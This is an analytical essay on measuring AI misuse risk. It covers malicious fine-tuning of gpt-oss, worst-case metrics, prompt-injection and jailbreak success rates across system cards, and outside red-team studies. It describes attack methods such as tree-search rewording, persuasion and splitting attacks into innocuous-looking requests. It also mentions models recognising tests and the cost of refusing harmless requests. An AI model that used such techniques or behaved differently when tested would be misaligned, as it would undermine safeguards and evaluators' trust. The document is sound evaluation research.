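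The gain was small partly because the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also rarely helped, as the trained model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, which a few hundred security exercises were unlikely to fix.

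The researchers tried other ways to raise the score, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points. They also estimated how far repeated attempts would go, with a variant of the usual formula:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, and an $\alpha$ below 1 allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. By their fit, solving 75% of the professional challenges takes 367 attempts, which would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones if $\alpha$ were 0.5. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could practically make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders.

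### Absolute and marginal risk in the release decision

OpenAI considered two questions before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would add much to what attackers could already do with existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, at least in biology, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues describe their results as one contribution to the decision, alongside threat models and available safeguards.

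A model can add little marginal risk and still have a high absolute risk. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60, the best existing open-weight model can reach 40 after fine-tuning, and each new release adds 3 points. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the seventh release reaches 61 and passes the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider both kinds of risk.

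Marginal risk also depends on the release date. OpenAI and SecureBio at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss scored higher. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, although its absolute risk did not change.

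Test scores also leave out part of the marginal risk. An attacker may prefer a model that is cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less likely to make things up, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count such factors. These factors could matter for gpt-oss-120b, which was designed to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

### Unequal comparisons

The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open-weight models, and on the long biology questions they got past those models' refusals with jailbreaks instead. This sounds like a flaw that favours OpenAI, but it mostly works the other way. Let $g$ be the points that the rivals would have gained from the same treatment, and $s$ the points by which the researchers fell short of the true worst case for gpt-oss. Then

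$$\text{measured lead} = \text{true lead} + g - s$$

Leaving out $g$ makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The measured lead is too small only if $s$ is larger than $g$, and the study estimates neither. The researchers expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which would make the lead an overestimate.

The comparison with o3 has a different weakness, because it places gpt-oss below the High threshold only if o3 was also below it, and o3 was close to that threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was one of the outside reviewers, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so a large part of the argument depended on whether models could find mistakes in laboratory protocols.

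### How high the ceiling is

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Eric Wallace described the aim at the time as a rough "upper bound" on the harm that adversaries could do. But the result, as with any fine-tuning test, is strictly a lower bound on $W(b)$. According to the model card, its cybersecurity results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". The study supports the judgement that OpenAI's best effort probably came close to the maximum, which is plausible given the quality of its training methods.

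The estimate may fall short of the true worst case because the training sets were small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The model also worked with simple tools, although other researchers had already improved results by having a lead agent divide the work among several helper agents. Finally, the researchers did no further pre-training to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

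Attackers can also use tools that did not exist at the time of the test. The developer of a hosted model can repeat its tests when better tools appear and restrict access if needed. Once weights have been downloaded, new results come too late to change the release decision. Cybersecurity has moved especially fast. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged that the leading models were still well below expert attackers. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. This progress is a reason to date any estimate of the old gpt-oss weights' ceiling, though it doesn't make them as capable as the newer model.

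OpenAI also left its third category of severe risk, AI self-improvement, out of the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss was far below the threshold and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks, so a little more training would have made little difference. They did test the released and anti-refusal versions on such tasks. Their reasoning fits the small gains in cybersecurity, which depends on similar skills, but they did not check it by training a version for self-improvement.

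Finally, most of the tests use harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. A model could be good at finding planted mistakes in a laboratory protocol without enabling a novice to make a weapon, or be bad at it and still help with a different step of the work. In cybersecurity, the researchers treat a low score as strong evidence that a model lacks necessary skills, but a high score would not have proved that it had reached High capability.

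### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, created TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers were not online, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It declined to rerun every test with a best-of-N set-up because it expected little improvement. Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it measures real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that nothing else would have filled the gap.

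METR's review was limited to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a company that retrains the model for legitimate biology and then publishes a more dangerous version.

METR's main remaining objection was about the threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI listed this among the recommendations it had adopted, but METR counted it as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how the pre-registration worked. An outsider can therefore check that fine-tuned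 gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not that either model was below the threshold OpenAI used to decide on release.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

### Who has repeated the procedure

Other people soon repeated the easier half of this process, removing the refusals. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. The released model's refusal rate does not apply to these versions.

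At least one other developer has since used a similar test before a release. Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), and has also released a smaller version. It fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The variants gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing.

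The company describes training for compliance but no separate effort to raise dangerous skills, and it does not state an attacker's budget. The result is therefore closer to a measurement of the safety gap than to OpenAI's estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. The company went further than OpenAI's study in one respect. It regarded a finding that Inkling did not advance dangerous capabilities as necessary but not sufficient, and also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

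Thinking Machines could rely on marginal risk because models at least as capable in these fields were already available to download. That argument weakens as a release gets closer to the frontier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received additional safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement refers readers to a model card and a forthcoming full evaluation report, but does not mention a maliciously fine-tuned version. Testing such a version matters more for a model with few open-weight rivals, because the developer has to rely mainly on its estimate of absolute risk.

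## Which number should decide whether a model is safe enough

Sampling a model, searching its less likely answers and fine-tuning it produce several numbers, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose models A and B face the same 100 harmful requests. Model A has a per-query risk of 0.1% on every request, while model B has a risk of 10% on one request and zero on the other 99.

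| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harmful rate | How often is an answer harmful? | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected harmful answers per million queries | How many harmful answers will users get? | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High quantile (here, the riskiest 1% of requests) | How risky are the worst requests? | 0.1% | 10% |
| ASR@1000 | What share of requests breaks within 1,000 tries? | 63% | 1% |
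| Average tries to first success | How much effort does a harmful answer take? | 1,000 on any request | 10 on one request, endless on the rest |
| Existence | Can the model give any harmful answer at all? | Yes | Yes |

The second row assumes that users send all 100 requests equally often.

### Accidents and persistent attackers

On that assumption, the two models cause accidental harm equally often. If the request that B fails on makes up a share $w$ of the queries, B's harmful rate is $0.1w$, so B is better when that request is rarer than one in 100 and worse when it is more common. B is also easier to repair. If the developer samples thirty answers to each request, either model will give about three harmful answers in total. All of B's come from the same request, which the developer can then block. A's are scattered across requests, and fixing those requests leaves the others as risky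 as before.

B is safer against nearly all persistent attackers. Someone with 1,000 tries gets a harmful answer from A 63% of the time, whatever they request. They get nothing harmful from B unless they make the one request it fails on, which succeeds after about 10 tries. But ASR counts all requests equally. If that one request is for a weapon and the other 99 are for insults, A is the better choice despite its much higher ASR@1000.

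Either model can look safer when judged by a quantile, depending on the cut-off. On the riskiest 1% of requests, B's risk is 100 times A's, but at the 95th percentile B's risk is zero and A's is 0.1%. Jones and colleagues also use the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 1%, that share is zero for A and 1% for B.

Real models show the same gap between the average and ASR@N. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per request at each of 49 decoding settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost no chance of success at low temperatures had a small chance at higher ones.

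Differences in the number of attempts undermine some published comparisons. In 2023, Huang's group reported that varying the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for the GCG attack. But the 89% used the best of 392 answers per request, while the 31% used a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% without any jailbreak, by repeating plain requests 50 times at a high temperature. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the answers.

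### Matching the measure to the person

For ordinary users, who ask once and mean no harm, the relevant measure is the expected number of harmful answers per million queries at the service's own settings. A developer needs a sample of real traffic to estimate this, and can't simply multiply a benchmark result by daily traffic, because benchmark requests differ from what users ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two common sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The developer also needs a high quantile of the risk across wordings, to check whether some are much riskier than the average.

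ASR@N suits cases where the threat is a persistent user of a hosted model, with N set to the number of tries the service allows in practice. At 50 tries, the rates are 4.9% for A and 1.0% for B. The choice of N matters because rankings can reverse as N grows, as Feng and colleagues found for two attacks.

An organised attacker can pay for more tries or for a better prompt, so cost is more informative than a fixed N. If one try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the first success costs $c/p$ on average. If the attacker first spends $F$ on a jailbreak that works for $m$ requests, the average cost per request is

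$$\frac{F}{m}+\frac{c}{p}$$

A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to develop adds only $14 per request if it is used for 1,000 requests. The cost of each attempt should include checking whether the answer is correct.

When people hold a model's weights, the relevant number is the model's harmful ability after tampering within a stated budget. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides these people into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. It notes that a team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The test should therefore use the budget of the most capable person likely to publish a modified version, even if most people who download the model could not modify it.

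The developer of a hosted model needs to know both the expected number of harmful answers and the resources an attack requires, because neither can be calculated from the other. For an open-weight release, the most important measure should be what the model can do after someone has tampered with it.

### When every model scores near 100%

One objection to worst-case measures is that every model fails with enough effort, so they all get the same score and the measure can't help anyone choose between them. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

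Kaur explains why a successful attack carries little information if it would be almost as likely to succeed on an acceptable model. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the attack succeeds on an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $q_1/q_0$. If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, the odds rise ninefold. If $q_0$ is instead 85%, they rise by only 6%.

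The remedy is to report how much effort the attack took. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another, released six months later. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, in FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while two other models had no known universal jailbreak below $14,000.

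Success rates over a few attempts also distinguish models, but they don't determine the success rate over many attempts. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical misuse 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. If the 1.4% chance were the same for every request, 100 independent attempts per request would get past the safeguards at least once for 76% of requests. If 1.4% of requests always got past the safeguards and the rest never did, the figure after 100 attempts would still be 1.4%.

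If scores are near 100% because tampering removes every model's refusals, refusal training gives a developer no reason to release any of the models' weights. The decision then depends on what the models can do once they comply.

### Harmful answers that add nothing

Worst-case tests can also count answers as harmful when they make no difference to anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Even an answer that breaks the rules may just repeat what a search engine would find.

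In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) generalised this into an argument about marginal risk. They ask analysts to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, show what risk the model adds, consider how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds no risk, and spam filters may already catch the phishing emails a model writes. But a model that people can fine-tune to make sexual images of a particular person without consent creates new harm. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found that several were incomplete, so those analyses could not by themselves show an increase in risk.

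The argument is a good reason to choose requests carefully and to check whether the answers are useful. A worst-case test is still needed, because marginal risk is the difference between what an attacker can achieve with the new model and without it, and estimating either requires serious effort. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models were not significantly better than the internet for finding information relevant to biological attacks. AISI has since reported that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help.

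Most later criticism concerns the baseline. Suppose an attacker could reach a score of 20 without AI, 57 with the best model already available and 60 with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 40 points against the first baseline and 3 against the second. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies. Some companies' policies also allow them to weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

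A moving baseline allows the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned of for open-weight releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same warning, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have no common baseline that would reveal the build-up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging an open-weight release against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Tse and colleagues recommend both a worst-case and a marginal analysis. That seems right to me, provided the developer also sets an absolute limit that does not move when a competitor releases something.

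### Filters, bans and the number of tries

The result of ten thousand tries may be irrelevant to a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. Beyer and colleagues note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a provider can spot large numbers of near-identical prompts more easily than one carefully prepared prompt.

A tester can include the bans in the measure. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $d$, the chance of success before a ban is

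$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With $d$ at 5%, someone using model A succeeds only 2% of the time. The request that model B is weak on still succeeds 69% of the time, because it takes so few tries. Bans therefore work well against low risks spread over many requests, but much less well against a single bad weakness. They also depend on stopping people from opening new accounts, since 35 accounts would bring the chance of success on A back to 50%.

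The objection fails completely for open-weight models. As Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs one can disable external filters, and no provider is monitoring its use.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero at every N, so a developer who trains only against the worst case may make the model useless. Suppose one query in 10,000 is harmful, and stricter training raises the refusal rate for harmless queries from 1% to 3%. Over a million queries, the stricter training causes about 20,000 more refusals of harmless queries and prevents at most 100 harmful answers. That could be worthwhile if the answers would help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they are insults.

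Beyer and colleagues recommend always reporting how often a model refuses harmless requests alongside its safety results, but few papers on defences do this. One such request is a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Tests for such refusals take little compute because the model answers each question only once, but the common ones are small. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, too few to distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 1% and 3%.

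The trade-off is worse for open-weight models because attackers can remove the extra refusals, while ordinary users who run the released version still encounter them.

### No test finds the true worst case

Every search for harmful behaviour stops at some point, and a better attacker might have continued. Casper and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to test every form of tampering. Researchers also have no agreed unit for attack effort, and measure it in training steps, tokens, compute or human work.

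Worst-case results are lower bounds on the harmful behaviour a model can be made to produce. A successful attack still proves that the model can behave harmfully, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of testing, as an "existence proof", from their criticism of comparisons. The strength of the evidence from a test that finds no harm depends on the rate of harm the tester wants to rule out.

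Kaur calculates how many clean answers a developer needs from the cost of being wrong. Let $O$ be the odds before the test that the harmful rate is unacceptable, and $L$ the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The developer should release only if the clean result multiplies those odds by no more than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O}$$

If the odds are even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, $\tau$ is 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, reaching that value takes 915 independent clean trials for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For much rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to say that this kind of testing can't establish whether the model is safe enough, and to name the other evidence they rely on. The calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, so a clean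 result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test.

### What a usable report contains

The table sets out what readers need in order to interpret a result, with an invented example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of requests, answers per request and what counts as a failure | 300 requests, 1,000 answers each; a request fails if any answer is harmful |
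| Decoding settings | Temperature, excluded tokens and standing instructions | Temperature 1, no tokens excluded, the service's usual instructions |
| Access | What the tester could see or change, and which safeguards were on | Prompts only, filters on, no prefilling |
| Budget | Money, computing, expert time and training data | $2,000 and 40 hours of expert time |
| Judge error | False alarms on a control set, and missed harmful answers | 2% of control requests wrongly failed; people found no missed answers in a sample |
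| Confidence interval | The result and its uncertainty across requests | 12% of requests failed, 95% interval 9% to 16% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | The rate for the same version and settings | 3% of 1,000 harmless requests |

The interval depends on the 300 requests, so collecting more answers to each would hardly narrow it. It should be wider still if many requests are variations on the same template. Kaur gives a standard approximation in which $n$ requests in groups of $m$, with correlation $\rho$ within each group, carry as much information as

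$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 requests are worth about 158.

A precise-looking result can be ambiguous if the report doesn't define what counts as a failure. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't work out the rate per answer from this. If one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, the rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Publishing the number of harmful answers to each prompt would let readers calculate the mean, the quantiles and ASR@N for any N up to the number of answers sampled.

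A skilled tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one independent attempt. A second attempt has to start again from the beginning. Kaur also recommends trying the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability, which serves the same purpose as a password-locked model.

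## What is reported for hosted models

Developers of hosted models publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new release. The cards report figures for two kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. In a harmful request, the user asks the model for something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding an instruction in an email, web page or file, and the attack succeeds if the user's AI agent follows it, for example by forwarding private messages. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still treats the two separately, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows in a section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

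Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection over up to 200 attempts, but both Anthropic and OpenAI still mostly publish average rates for harmful requests. Repetition matters at least as much for harmful requests, because a user sees each refusal and can ask again at once. Someone who plants an injection can send the same email to many inboxes, but usually can't watch the agent respond.

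### Harmful requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no standing instructions, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless. In the Claude app, whose standing instructions include safety guidance, the figure was 99.53%. The harmful rate was about 11 times as high without those instructions, which anyone using the API can leave out. Both tests excluded the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in the live service. The grading was deliberately strict and flagged some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. The model refused 0% of harmless requests through the API and 0.34% in the app.

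These averages don't show whether models fail to refuse the same requests every time. In a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, testers ran 61 malicious requests ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. It failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs. Those failures could all come from six requests or be spread over 59, so the share of requests it failed to refuse at least once in ten tries could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. Anthropic could calculate this share from the data it already has.

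OpenAI also reports averages. Its standard tests use an automatic grader to check that answers to harmful requests are not unsafe and that the model complies with harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The non-refusal rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the requests would eventually succeed. OpenAI adds classifiers and offline detection to the live service and is more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk. Repeated tries from one account are therefore not independent draws from a fixed system, and the usual formula for $N$ attempts could overstate the risk.

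Newer models don't always score better on these tests, so developers can't assume that one version's result holds for the next. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, lower than the 96.34% of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model also scored slightly lower than Opus 5. According to Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, OpenAI's own StrongREJECT score fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

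### Prompt injection over many attempts

Anthropic's multi-attempt figures for prompt injection go back at least to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 4.7% in one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 0% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
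| Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | 31.5% per attempt |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1 | The same benchmark, enlarged | 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With an independent 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the success rate would have been 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rate rose more slowly, presumably because some targets were much harder than others. The share of attacks that were still unsuccessful fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. If it fell by the same proportion again, it would be about 21% after 1,000 attempts, though two data points are a weak basis for a forecast.

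VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures and adds that safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%. Safeguards helped far more in web browsing, where VentureBeat reports a drop from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

The table does not show a trend, because the attacks and tasks changed between releases. Even the same model can get very different scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, while Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published less than six weeks after Opus 5's release, gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two, Anthropic stopped reporting results for older models that recent attack competitions had targeted, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new results also include a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model.

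The benchmark does allow comparisons between companies. Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most others. But Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their defences against injection, while the other companies' public services may have had such defences switched on. The attacks were also a fixed set, chosen because they had worked on several models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 also relied on known attacks and, according to VentureBeat, covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services.

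### Attackers that learn

Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find working injections. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes, which are classifiers that check incoming material for injected instructions.

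| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1 but protected only two more scenarios. They would help a lot against an attacker with one attempt but very little against one with 200. At a 12.8% success rate, an attacker needs only about five independent attempts for an even chance of success, so results for 5 and 20 attempts would be more informative than the result for 200.

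The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes and broke 31 of the same 40 scenarios. Better training of the attacker therefore raised the success rate per attempt sixfold. The 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding may also be partly due to a weak attacker at the time.

Anthropic considers the new test "highly permissive" because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios it was tested on. A real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That is a good reason not to read 56.9% as a forecast of ordinary use. But the attacker still broke 36 scenarios with the probes on, so working attacks do exist.

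It is also unclear which model these figures describe. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a cybersecurity risk, the service passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the new test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier had probably removed the more dangerous requests. The combined result is the relevant one for users, since a hijacked agent does the same damage whichever model runs it.

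Anthropic's results for web browsing are much better. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 test environments, with ten attempts in each. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.7% of similar environments. The attacks were again a fixed set, developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 5 had scored 0% across 129 browser scenarios in its own card, according to The Decoder, but the later set succeeded against it in seven of the 110 environments with the safeguards off.

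### Expert time as a measure

Anthropic tests some harmful requests with persistent attackers, mainly in cybersecurity. In one automated test, a model without safety training gets 400 calls to the target and tries to make it carry out a task such as a ransomware attack. The attacker is told when a safeguard blocks it and can erase a failed attempt by returning to an earlier point in the conversation. A program checks whether the attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

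Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for two of 100 questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak.

Hours of expert work are useful because they put very different methods of attack on one scale. The UK AI Security Institute's 10 minutes and seven hours for two leading systems were times to a success, whereas the 74 hours ended without one. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, with an average search time of $\mu$ hours, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours would be

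$$e^{-T/\mu}$$

Setting the probability of finding nothing in $T$ hours to 5% gives an average search time of $\mu \approx T/3$, so 74 hours without a success rule out average search times below about 25 hours at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three applied to time. The estimate is rough because testers learn as they go and the next team may know a better method.

Finding a jailbreak takes expert time, but someone who copies a published one needs almost none. Anthropic takes this into account when it grades jailbreaks, considering how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain them. It reports no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that reached its "critical" grade.

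The hours also depend on what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those ten they obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic did not count any of the 11 as a break, because its policy allowed the individual requests and the weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. A control run with only the weaker model would test this, and if Anthropic is wrong, the 74 hours are much less reassuring.

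### An independent test of 7,826 requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the largest outside test of these models against harmful requests in general. It first appeared in June 2026, and its current version covers Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, tested on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had an open-weight model without refusals write the attacks. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was.

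All three models faced two of the attacks. In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising ones and rewrites them for up to three rounds. In persuasion, the attacker rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken by tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Requests broken by persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
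| Average of the two attacks | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Requests broken by at least one (possible range) | 8.5–11.5% | 5.0–5.4% | 8.8–16.4% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Franco's main comparison uses the average success rate of the two attacks. An attacker can try both, so the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds is closer to a worst case. The published counts give only a range for this share because they don't show how many requests both attacks broke. For Fable 5.1, the share could be almost twice the average.

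The models differed most under persuasion. In tree search, most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from returning empty replies to many prompts. When they did answer, the two models were about equally easy to break. An empty reply could come from a filter or the model, and the test can't fully distinguish them, though for someone using the service, either one prevents harm.

Fable 5.1's apparent decline is less certain, because Franco attacked it with a newer model than the one used against the other models. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped tree search and persuasion about equally, but that the gap between the two Fable models disappears under tree search when only answered attempts are counted. The study's results contradict the claim that the gap disappears, since they show 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The much larger gap under persuasion is still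 hard to explain by the attacker alone. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether the change of attacker explains the difference.

The rates also depend on the judges. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the answers that an initial scorer had flagged, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. If one of the five votes had been enough, Fable 5.1's average would have been 9.9% and Opus 4.8's 10.4%. If all five had been required, the averages would have been 4.1% and 1.4%, which reverses the order. The panel never saw answers that the initial scorer missed, so the true rates could be higher. People checked only small samples. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a defensive framing and then supplied the harmful content, which a judge that read only the opening would miss. Anthropic describes the same pattern in Fable 5.1's answers about drugs.

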